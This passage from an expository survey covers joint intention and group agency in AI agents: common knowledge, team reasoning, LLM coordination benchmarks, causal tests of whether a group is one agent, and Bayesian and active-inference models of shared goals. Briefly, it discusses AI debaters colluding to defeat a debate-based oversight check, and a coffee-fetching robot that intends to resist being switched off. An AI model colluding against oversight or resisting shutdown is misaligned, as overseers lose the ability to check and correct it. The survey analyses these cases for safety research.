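where t is the probability that its teammates don't already know, M is the cost of the resulting poor coordination, and C is the cost of the message. For example, if t is 0.1, M is 50 and C is 2, the expected loss from silence is 5, so the agent sends the message. If M is only 5, the expected loss is 0.5 and the agent stays silent. STEAM itself used rough values such as "low" and "high". In good visibility, its pilots did not announce that they had reached a waypoint, but they did announce enemy tanks, because a misunderstanding about tanks could be disastrous. A pilot that stayed silent was betting that the team already shared the belief.

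### Common knowledge and the coordinated attack

Levesque and colleagues assume that team members can always reach the mutual belief their definition requires. A result about computer networks shows that this is a strong assumption. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write E p for "everyone in the group knows p", E² p for "everyone knows that everyone knows p", and so on. A fact p is common knowledge if Eᵏ p holds for every k.

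The extra levels can matter even with two children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that somebody is muddy. But for all Alice knows, her forehead is clean and Bob sees no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows. Their father then announces in front of both that at least one of them is muddy, and asks each child whether they can prove that they are muddy. Both answer no. Alice now reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and both answer yes the second time their father asks. Both already knew that somebody was muddy, but his announcement made it common knowledge.

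Messages can't always replace a public announcement. In the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978, two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They start with no plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

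General A sends "attack at dawn", and the message arrives, but A doesn't know that it did and so will not attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. B doesn't know that it did, and realises that A will not attack without it, so B will not attack either. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but each delivery adds only one level of knowledge, and a coordinated attack requires infinitely many.

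A short proof shows that no cleverer exchange of messages would help. Suppose some protocol guaranteed that the generals attack together or not at all, and take the case in which they attack after the fewest deliveries. The sender of the last delivered message attacks without finding out whether it arrived, so that general would also attack if the message were lost and no later one arrived. Since the protocol guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other would attack too. They would then have attacked after one fewer delivery, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. The smallest number cannot be zero, because without any deliveries the generals have no plan to attack.

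Halpern and Moses prove that generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. They also prove that when messages may be lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, and no messages are needed. Even reliable messages cannot create common knowledge if their delivery times are uncertain, because a fact has to become common knowledge for all members at the same instant.

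Real systems work without full common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe weaker versions in which everyone learns the fact eventually, or within a fixed time, and likewise learns that everyone will learn it, and so on. These are enough for many tasks. The three robots with the crate, for example, don't all need to stop at the same second. Randomised protocols, the subject of *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), can allow a small chance that one general attacks alone.

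Designers can also give agents the information before they start, just as licensed drivers all learned what a red light means before driving. For example, a developer can give every agent the same instructions and tell each one that the others have them. Mutual belief is easier to reach because beliefs can be false. Agents that assume every broadcast arrives can reach it with one message, although they will be wrong whenever the message gets lost.

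Halpern and Moses note that if processors' knowledge is based on the contents of a common memory, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. A shared plan file doesn't give language-model agents this common knowledge, because an agent that has just read the latest version can't tell from the file alone whether its teammates have read it too.

### "What should we do?"

Agents can't always deduce what to do, even from common knowledge that everyone is rational. In the game Hi-Lo, two players choose "high" or "low" without communicating. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

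| | Player 2 chooses high | Player 2 chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses high | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Standard game theory cannot derive the choice of high, even though it seems obviously right. The theory assumes that each player makes a *best response*, the choice with the highest expected payoff given what they expect the other to do. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will choose high with probability h, the expected payoff is 2h for high and 1 − h for low, so high is better only if h is above one third. If both players expect low, low is the best response for each, and both expectations are correct. Both choosing low is therefore a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. Knowing that the other player is rational does not settle the choice, because that player's best response also depends on what they expect.

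Real players, however, do choose high in experiments. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, report one in which 54 of 56 students did so, even in a version where high paid ten and low paid nine. They explain this by team reasoning, an idea that Michael Bacharach and others had developed and that Pacherie's account also uses. Each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", and the answer is that both should choose high. Gold and Sugden's basic version of team reasoning requires common knowledge that every member thinks of the group as a single unit of agency, that all members want to maximize the same measure of group success, and that one combination of actions achieves this.

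Gold and Sugden use this idea to define collective intentions as the intentions that team reasoning produces. They think that definitions based only on the members' intentions and beliefs are too broad. For example, suppose two people want the same resource, and both know that the first always demands it and the second always backs down. Each intends their own action and correctly expects the other's, which seems to satisfy Tuomela and Miller's core conditions, but they are hardly acting together. On Gold and Sugden's definition, whether two players who choose high have a collective intention depends on how they reasoned.

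For Bacharach, whether a player thinks in terms of "we" depends on framing, meaning the concepts that come to mind when someone looks at the situation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When people play it once, anonymously and for money, typically 40 to 50 percent cooperate. Bacharach explains this by proposing that some players see a problem for "us" and others see a problem for "me". Sugden adds that team reasoners may want assurance before they act. He compares endorsing team reasoning to ratifying a treaty that takes effect only once enough other countries have ratified it.

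The experiment with the students is not strong evidence for team reasoning, because cruder reasoning leads to the same choice. A player who assumes the partner is equally likely to choose high or low expects a payoff of 1 from high and 0.5 from low. A player who has good evidence that the partner will choose high can also reach that choice by best response. If the player lacks such evidence, reasoning as a team does not make the partner any more likely to reason that way too. Team reasoning adds an explanation of how both players could come to expect high. That explanation is more plausible for copies of one model, which tend to reason alike, than for two strangers.

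Gold and Sugden's version also does not determine which combination to choose when several are equally good, as when two robots must take opposite corners of a table. People often break such ties using *focal points*, options that stand out to everyone. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some instructions were only to pick an answer, while others were to guess a partner's answer or try to match it.

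When simply told to pick, with no mention of a partner, the models matched one another more often than people did. When the instructions mentioned a partner, the models' advantage shrank, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. This suggests that much of the models' agreement comes from similar habits of choice rather than from trying to coordinate. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote long justifications and then fell back on a rule such as choosing the first option, even though the experimenters had shuffled the options.

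### Applying the definitions to language-model agents

Singh (1990), in *Group Intentions*, objected that definitions based on mutual belief require too much communication and too much reasoning about other minds, and that they also leave out how groups are organised. A house-building team may intend to put the roof on after the walls, even though the crew that builds the walls leaves for another job and does not care about the roof. Singh therefore defines a group's intentions from the outside, using its structure and its members' strategies. The objection is fair against theories that claim to cover every kind of group intention, but weaker against the same theories as definitions of joint intention, because a group can pursue a goal that its members do not share.

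The logical definitions are also difficult to apply to language-model agents. They assume that agents have definite beliefs and goals, and applying them requires finding out what those are. In STEAM, an engineer could inspect the "team state", which recorded what the agent thought the team believed. A language-model agent may have a written goal in its context, but the text does not show whether the agent will keep to the goal or what would make the agent abandon it.

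*Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) proposes storing intentions outside the agents, as shared objects that the agents can register, monitor and retire. This would make a team's stated intentions easy to check, but the agents would not be committed to those intentions if they ignored the record. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026), which draws on the work of Cohen and Levesque and of Grosz and Kraus, warns that people and agents may interpret the same written goal differently and that the goal may become outdated.

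Messages between the agents are also a weak point. The logical definitions treat a belief as the same proposition for every member, but according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the meaning of messages between language-model agents can drift over several rounds without an obvious error at any step. The three robots might then all report agreement while believing slightly different things about the bridge. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent may invent details missing from a message, ignore its partner or forget what it heard.

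In *AgentsNet*, a 2025 test in which agents solve problems by messaging their neighbours in a network, some agents adopted a strategy and followed it without telling their neighbours. Others agreed on one too late to carry it out. STEAM's exchange of requests and confirmations was meant to prevent the first kind of failure. But some agents noticed conflicts between other agents' answers and helped resolve them, much as they would if they intended that their teammates succeed.

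The agents' written reasoning offers some evidence about whether they think as individuals or as a team. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common project. One agent wrote that contributing nothing was a viable way to maximise its personal gains, while agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote about maintaining cooperation in the group. Writing about maintaining cooperation resembles team reasoning, but an agent that expects to gain individually from cooperation could write much the same thing.

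*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) counted how often agents proposed, accepted or referred to a target that two or more of them would pursue together. For Google's Gemini, such joint targets appeared in 39.1% of messages to teammates and 24.6% of scratchpad entries. The scratchpad mentions are some evidence that the targets also played a part in the agents' own planning. But counts of mentions mainly indicate whether the agents want the same thing. A joint persistent goal also requires an agent that privately learns the target is out of reach to tell its teammates, which these counts do not test.

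## A causal test for whether a group is one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues test whether a group is one agent without trying to establish what each member believes and intends. They check whether a simpler model, which treats the group as one rational decision-maker, correctly predicts its behaviour. The predictions must also hold when someone intervenes, because things without goals can produce useful results by accident.

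### Agents as systems that adapt

The test builds on earlier work about single agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, even if it happens to be the perfect size, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

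In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%, and the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, so it should head right. If the ice sent it the wrong way 75% of the time, and the mouse had learned this, it should head left. They represent this with two kinds of variable. *Object variables* describe what happens on one occasion, such as the direction the mouse chooses and the square it reaches. *Mechanism variables* describe the rules behind those events, such as how slippery the ice is and what policy the mouse follows. An experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether the mouse's policy changes in response.

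Further interventions can show what the mouse wants as an end in itself. If its position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so it tries to reach a square only to get the cheese.

The result depends on what the investigator counts as part of the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same applies to most programs trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stay fixed after training.

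### From several agents to one

Jørgensen and colleagues work with *causal games*, which are causal models in which some variables are players' decisions. A *utility function* scores each outcome by how well it serves a player's goal. A *rationality relation* lists, for every setting of the other mechanisms, the policies that a player with this utility function could adopt. Their main example allows only best responses. A decision's mechanism is an agent, relative to a utility function and a rationality relation, if its policy is always on the list.

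This definition alone excludes nothing, because every policy is a best response if all outcomes are equally good, and so anything counts as an agent with a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one that behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock, but not a faulty controller that switches to an arbitrary rule whenever conditions change, because its behaviour varies and a constant utility function permits any variation. So an investigator also has to propose a goal that rules out some behaviour.

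To move from members to group, Jørgensen and colleagues use *causal abstraction*, in which a simpler causal model gives the same answers about interventions as a detailed one. The connection between the two models has three parts:

1. An alignment matches each variable in the simple model with one or more in the detailed model. For example, the group's action might correspond to all the members' actions.
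2. A value mapping, τ, translates outcomes. Two robots' pushes might become one combined force.
3. An intervention mapping, ω, translates changes in the members' mechanisms into changes in the group's.

The simple model is a *mechanized abstraction* if it makes no difference whether one intervenes first and then translates, or translates first and then intervenes. For every intervention y that ω covers, including no intervention at all,

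P(τ(V)) after y = P\*(V\*) after ω(y),

where V stands for the detailed model's object variables, and the asterisks mark the simple model. If the players' policies can settle into several equilibria, the two models must produce the same set of probability distributions. The abstraction is *strong* if every intervention on the simple model also corresponds to at least one on the detailed model. A group counts as one agent when some valid abstraction contains a single agent in its place.

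### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic systems were already a puzzle for causal models of agents. Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that one apparently reasonable diagram, in which only the critic is an agent, implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies the actor as an agent too, with its own goal. Kenton and colleagues also suggested, without giving an argument, that a coarser diagram with one agent was accurate as well, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is.

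Suppose the actor can give a table a gentle push or a hard one. The gentle push gets it to the wall with probability 20%, the hard one with probability 70%. A reward follows 90% of the time if the table is at the wall and 10% of the time if it isn't. An accurate critic scores each push by its expected reward:

- gentle: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- hard: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor chooses the hard push. If an experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities, the critic's scores become 0.74 for gentle and 0.34 for hard, and the actor switches to the gentle push. An agent that maximised expected reward would make the same two choices. The proof covers every combination of these probabilities in a system with two actions and two states. The actor on its own does not respond to the reward, because if the experimenter had frozen the critic's scores before the swap, the actor would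 have kept pushing hard.

However, the one-agent model has no variable for the critic, so it cannot predict what the pair will do if someone tampers with the scores. An engineer who wanted to stop the pair might tamper with them, and would need the detailed model to predict the effect.

### Ruling out a group agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. The simple model must be a strong abstraction, each mechanism behind the group's decision must stay the same whatever the other mechanisms are, and the translation must keep apart all the states on which the decision directly depends.

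Suppose there are ten pumps, each of which starts at its own fixed water level. Since no pump changes its rule, the group can't change its rule either. But if the translation merged "high" and "very high" water into one state, the group might seem to change its rule when storms became more common, even though only the frequency of each water level had changed.

They suggest using such results to check AI debate, a safety proposal in which AI systems argue against each other and which could fail if the systems colluded. This check would offer limited reassurance about language models. Once trained, a debater follows a fixed rule from everything it reads to what it writes, so it could meet the condition on mechanisms. But training might have fixed a rule that leads both debaters to collude. They would then defeat the purpose of the debate without together being a non-trivial agent in the technical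 sense.

### When sharing a goal is not enough

Two agents can share a goal without forming one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with the payoffs of the Hi-Lo game. If each player makes a definite choice that is a best response to the other's, the game has two solutions: both choose high, or both choose low. One agent that controlled both choices would always pick high. The one-agent model fails because its set of solutions differs from that of the two players.

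It succeeds if each player chooses assuming that the other will then adapt. Both then choose high, as they would by team reasoning. So whether two partners with the same joint goal pass as one agent depends on how they reason.

Kenton and colleagues' method errs in the opposite direction. In their example, a human and a robot share a utility function, but only the human knows what the human prefers. The method assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as incorrect. An investigator relying on it could mistake joint agency for a group agent.

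### Five countries and their voters

To apply the idea to larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The number a measures the benefit of polluting, b how quickly that benefit runs out, and d the harm from global pollution. The simple model leaves out the citizens and gives each country a utility function of the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D.

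One more unit of q also adds one unit to Q. A country therefore does best where the derivative of its utility with respect to q is zero:

A − 2Bq − 2DQ = 0, which gives q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q.

If the other countries together pollute R, then Q = q + R, and the country's best response is

q = (A − 2DR) / (2(B + D)).

Take two countries with A = 12 and B = D = 1. In equilibrium, each pollutes 2 units. If a campaign lowers A to 9 in one country, that country's pollution falls to 1. The other country adapts, as an agent would, by raising its pollution to 2.5, although nobody there has changed their preferences.

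In the simulation, taxes or advocacy lowered the citizens' values of a by varying amounts. Jørgensen and colleagues first estimated each country's ratio D/B, mostly by changing preferences only in the other countries. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes in citizens' preferences to translate each set into a ratio A/B for each country, and tested it on 500 more sets. They compared the resulting predictions with a baseline that always predicted the pollution level that occurred when preferences didn't change.

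They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. To keep the reports honest, citizens typically pay for any loss their report causes others. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want. Under random dictator, one citizen chosen at random decides for the country.

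| Voting rule | Average error of the country model | Average error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The VCG result follows from algebra. The sum of the citizens' utilities is a function of the same form, so each country is exactly one agent. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect estimates.

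Median voting has no such guarantee, and the low error is weaker evidence than it looks. The country model can reproduce any pollution levels exactly if each country's A/B is set to 2(q + (D/B)·Q). Since the network receives every citizen's change as input, it could learn to predict pollution directly and set the ratios to match. A better comparison would be a second network that predicts pollution without assigning goals to countries. Another option would be to let each country's ratio depend only on its own citizens.

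A suitable mapping may exist under random dictator even though the network failed to find one. The same preferences also lead to different pollution levels depending on which citizen is drawn as dictator, so no fixed prediction can match them all. Once the dictators are known, each country acts exactly as one citizen wants and therefore has a goal, though that goal may change with the next draw.

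### Degrees of goal-directedness

The definition of an abstraction gives a yes-or-no answer, but a group may fit the one-agent model only partly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a graded measure for individual agents. It compares how well we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence and by assuming that it acts at random.

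Suppose a mouse can go left or right and runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based model also gives this choice a probability of 80%. A model's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse does. The goal-based model scores −0.50 and a random guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69.

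On this measure, a system always scores zero for a constant utility function, which gives no reason to expect anything but random behaviour, and for any goal it cannot affect. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a test on a small grid, optimal policies scored lower, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

An investigator could apply the measure to a group by treating all the members' actions as one decision, but a high score would not distinguish a group agent from partners with a joint goal. The score also depends on which variables the investigator chooses. Any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of acting exactly as it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. To calculate the measure, the investigator must be able to run different policies in the same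 environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough.

### Who chooses the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every attribution of agency depends on a "reference frame", a set of four commitments that include where to draw the boundary between a system and its environment and which causal variables to use. A system may therefore count as an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from either behaviour or a model's internal states. They recommend studying how it emerges in simulations.

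The causal test is open to this objection, since the actor-critic system is two agents in one model and one agent in another. But both descriptions can be correct, and neither is arbitrary. Once an investigator has fixed the variables and mappings, a model that predicts a hard push is wrong if the pair pushes gently. The larger danger is that the investigator will pick the variables and mappings after seeing the data, since with enough freedom an investigator can fit some goal to almost any group. Choosing the mappings first and testing them on new interventions would reduce that danger, but it would not settle whether the group really has the goal, as List's account requires, or only behaves as if it did.

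### What an agent intends

A causal model can also help separate what an agent intends from the side effects of its actions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) roughly defines an outcome as intended if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

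An action may be worthwhile to an agent only because of several outcomes together, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that explains the choice. It also counts necessary means as intended. A robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans and to resist being switched off, since it could skip either step if the result were guaranteed.

By the same reasoning, the robot that pushes a table to get to its charger intends to move the table, but only as a means. Finding that two robots both intend to move a table is therefore not enough to show that they have a joint goal.

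In the actor-critic case, the definition gives different answers for the actor and for the pair. If every push were certain to bring a reward but the critic's scores stayed the same, the actor would still prefer the push with the higher score, so it does not intend the reward. The simple model treats the pair as a single agent. With the reward certain, every push would be equally good to that agent, so it does intend the reward. However, Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to one decision by one agent. It can therefore describe what a group agent intends, but not the interlocking plans of a joint intention.

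### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls for a general mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. The theory should use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so that a company and its employees are both agents. These objects should represent something like goals and beliefs, and the theory should be able to describe conflicts between levels, such as a company gaining agency at its employees' expense. Kulveit's working test is whether treating the collective as an agent helps to predict its behavior.

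Jørgensen and colleagues meet the demand for sameness because their definition of an agent applies to both the detailed model and the simple one. Conflict between levels is harder for them to describe because their group model replaces the members instead of including them. A company in that model, for example, cannot easily have a goal about its own staff.

A reviewer of Kulveit's post sketched a toy model in which intention at one level does not carry over to the next. Two players can each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip, and both choose to flip. Each may have a good reason, such as expecting the other to exploit any predictable choice. But for the pair as a single agent, flipping is never better than choosing the best of the four combinations of heads and tails, so no joint goal makes it the uniquely right choice. A joint goal can, however, make it uniquely right for both players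 to choose heads.

Whether members benefit from belonging to a larger agent is a separate question. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. They adapt this from active inference, a theory that agents perceive and act to reduce the mismatch between their model of the world and their observations. An agent that likes cats, for example, gives a high probability to petting one. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. To combine agents, Lee and colleagues raise each member's probability for an outcome to a power that reflects the member's weight, multiply the results, and rescale these products to add up to 1 across all outcomes. A member gains if its expected welfare is higher under the combined distribution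 than under its own.

Suppose two agents with equal weight both give outcome X a probability of 0.90. The first gives Y 0.09 and Z 0.01, and the second gives Y 0.01 and Z 0.09. Their combined distribution gives X about 0.94 and Y and Z about 0.03 each. Each agent's expected welfare rises from about −0.36 to −0.32, because the combined distribution puts more probability on X, which both favour.

Lee and colleagues prove that such mutual gains are impossible with two outcomes, because the combined probability lies between the members' own and at least one member's favourite outcome becomes less likely. With any number of outcomes, mutual gains are also impossible if the group takes a plain weighted average of its members' probabilities. Lee and colleagues compare this average to a random dictator, since it is equivalent to picking one member by lot and following that member's distribution.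 In the example, averaging would leave X at 0.90 and lower each member's welfare to about −0.45.

Even with three or more outcomes, some sets of agents cannot all gain, no matter how they are weighted. An agent made of subagents may also gain by joining a group while one of its subagents loses. The model leaves out much of what holds real groups together, and its agents do not distinguish expecting an outcome from wanting it. The model also does not determine whether an existing group is an agent. A company could pass the causal test of Jørgensen and colleagues even if many of its employees would be better off outside it.

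## Simulations of agents that infer a shared goal

An agent that wants to work with others has to find out what they are trying to do, and often nobody tells it. Researchers have built simulated agents that work this out from one another's movements, to see whether inference alone can bring separate agents to pursue one goal. Most of these simulations rely on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a goal G after an action a:

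P(G | a) = P(a | G) × P(G) / P(a).

Here P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand (the prior), P(a | G) is how likely the action would be if that were the goal (the likelihood), and P(a) is how likely the action was overall.

Suppose robots A and B have hold of a table, and B thinks they are equally likely to be taking it to the wall or to the door. A steps left. B estimates that A would do this with probability 80% if the goal were the wall and 40% if it were the door. The probability of the wall rises to

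(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67.

Each further step to the left doubles the odds, so the probability is 80% after two steps and 89% after three. If B starts stepping left, A gets evidence for the wall too, and the two beliefs converge.

B gets the likelihoods by inverse planning, which means working out how good each action would be for A under each goal and assuming that A usually picks a good one. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's value and β sets how reliably A picks the best action. If stepping left is worth one point more than stepping right, A steps left 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4. When β is 0, A moves at random and B learns nothing about A's goal by watching.

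### Planning for an imagined "we"

B can know the goal without knowing which part to play. B could model A's plans, but those depend on A's model of B, and so on. *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) avoids this regress by having each player imagine a single agent that controls both players.

In their games, two players move coloured circles around a small grid. Each attempted move costs a point. The round ends when a player reaches a square of their own colour, which earns ten points, so both players score only if they arrive on the same turn. A simulated player can plan in two ways. When competing, it maximises its own score and expects the other player to head for the goal without taking any notice of it. When cooperating, it imagines an agent that chooses both players' moves to maximise

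w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the players' scores and w is the weight on player 1. It then makes its own share of those moves. This is team reasoning extended to a whole sequence of actions. After each round, the player uses Bayes' rule to judge whether the other was cooperating or competing, and can respond in kind.

In one game, one player has to walk around the other and finishes with 7 points to the other's 9. With equal weights, the imagined agent is indifferent about who takes the detour, so the players infer w from earlier rounds. Whoever gave way last time then becomes more likely to give way again, and a stubborn player can gain from this.

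Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with people playing four games, with about 50 pairs in each game and 30 rounds per pair. The model's predicted rates of cooperation correlated with the pairs' actual rates at 0.96 or 0.97 in every game. Versions that could only compete or only cooperate did worse, and in one game their correlations were close to zero. However, the model predicted each round after seeing the same pair's earlier rounds, so some of its success may reflect pairs repeating their earlier behavior.

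The imagined agent exists only as a separate simulation in each player, so it is not a group agent. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) calls this approach the "Imagined We" and gives the imagined mind joint beliefs, desires and intentions. The players' versions of that mind can diverge, and players can communicate to realign them.

Hunting games test whether a team can settle on one of several equally good targets. In *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"*, each simulated hunter infers the intention of an imagined agent whose body parts are the hunters. These hunters maintained high team performance, as people did, but agents trained by reinforcement learning with shared rewards did not. Shared rewards alone may not settle which option to choose, as in the Hi-Lo game. Gong, Tang and colleagues, in *Exploring an Imagined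 "We" in Collective Hunting*, found that people kept cooperating without communication even with many possible targets. In these studies, "commitment" means the team stays with its target. It does not require the mutual obligations Gilbert describes, or a duty to report that the target has escaped.

### Dividing the work in a kitchen

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied Bayes' rule to the question of who does what. Their agents prepare salads in simulated kitchens based on the video game *Overcooked*, for example by chopping a tomato and a lettuce, putting both on a plate and delivering it. The agents see the whole kitchen but cannot exchange messages.

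In Bayesian Delegation, each agent considers every way of assigning the available tasks. With two agents and two tasks there are four possibilities, including both agents working on the same task. Each agent starts with a prior that favours tasks that can be finished quickly. It then updates this prior using only what an outside observer could have seen, leaving out its private knowledge of what it intends, and acts on the most probable assignment. If that assignment puts two agents on one task, each plans for both as a central planner would and carries out its own part. Agents using this method discovered that they could pass food across a counter.

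Wang and colleagues compared this method with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with 20 runs of each. The table gives the average number of time steps taken, with a limit of 100.

| Type of agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, but never updates it | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updates, but starts with all assignments equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 |
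| Never shares a task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Does its own quickest task and ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two agents, learning from the partner's behaviour saved only about two steps on average. The prior mattered far more, because agents that all begin with a good idea of who is best placed for each task can often coordinate without inferring anything. Inference helped more with three agents, and in a kitchen where a counter separated two agents making the salad. Neither could make it alone, and they could combine the ingredients in several orders, so agents that did not learn could choose the same order only by luck.

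Forty-five people also watched scenes from the kitchens and judged what each agent was trying to do. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the alternatives did. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) used another cooperative game and found that agents that inferred their partners' intentions improved team performance, including with human partners.

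Agents using Bayesian Delegation can't tell when their part of a shared task is over. An agent that has passed all the ingredients across the counter should move on, but it can't recognise that the rest is up to its partner. Wang and colleagues also expect larger teams to need hierarchies, norms and conventions.

### How active inference works

Active inference uses the same kind of probabilistic reasoning for both perceiving and acting. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed it as a theory of the brain, and others now use it to design artificial agents. An agent starts with a generative model, which describes how hidden states of the world produce what it observes. For a single moment, the model is

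P(o, s) = P(o | s) × P(s),

where o is an observation and s a hidden state, such as a partner's goal. A full model also describes how actions change the state.

Bayes' rule would give the exact probability of each hidden state, but with many states and time steps the calculation is usually too long. The agent instead keeps an approximate belief, Q(s), and adjusts it to minimise the *variational free energy*:

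F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)].

D measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. E[ln P(o | s)] measures how well the belief explains the observation, averaged over the states that the agent considers possible. A belief therefore has low free energy if it explains the observation without moving further from the prior than necessary.

Suppose B leaves the probability of the wall at 50% after A's first step to the left. The free energy is then 0.57. At 90% it is 0.66, because B is more confident than the evidence supports. The minimum is 0.51, at 67%, the probability given by Bayes' rule.

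To choose a plan, the agent predicts what it would observe and calculates the *expected free energy*:

G = −(expected information gain) − E[ln P(o)].

The information gain is how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs about hidden states. P(o) here represents the agent's preferences as prior beliefs, rather than a forecast, and gives high probabilities to the observations the agent wants. For instance, an agent that prefers warmth has a model in which it feels warm, and it acts to make that true. The agent is more likely to choose plans with a lower G.

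Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to winning and 0.1 to losing. A direct route wins 60% of the time and gives the agent no information, so its expected free energy, G, is 0.98. A detour wins only 50% of the time, which would make G 1.20, but an information gain of 0.30 lowers it to 0.90. The agent prefers the lower G, so it favours the detour. A reward-maximising agent that plans far enough ahead will also give up some immediate reward for useful information, so this behaviour does not sharply distinguish active inference.

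### Leaders and followers

In *Interactive inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) simulated two active-inference agents in a maze with a red button and a blue button. The agents succeed if both reach the same button. Each agent sees the other's position and has a belief about the joint goal, which specifies a button for each agent and so has four possible values.

In the leaderless version, both agents start by giving the goals "both red" and "both blue" a probability of 50% each. Over 100 repetitions, the pairs made errors at first, then settled on one colour and succeeded almost every time. When the researchers made one agent change its mind, the pair usually recovered within a few trials. In a control simulation, the agents could not infer a goal from each other's positions. They still learned after each trial whether they had succeeded, but they kept switching colours and did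 much worse. This is good evidence that inference, rather than trial and error, produced most of the agreement.

In the other version, only the leader knows that the goal is red. It can take a three-move route through the middle, which reveals the colour only at the last step, or a five-move route around the edge, which reveals it early. Leaders usually took the long route in the first few trials and switched to the short one as the follower became more certain. People behave similarly in a version of this task. When the researchers removed the information term from the expected free energy, leaders signalled less often and the success rate rose more slowly.

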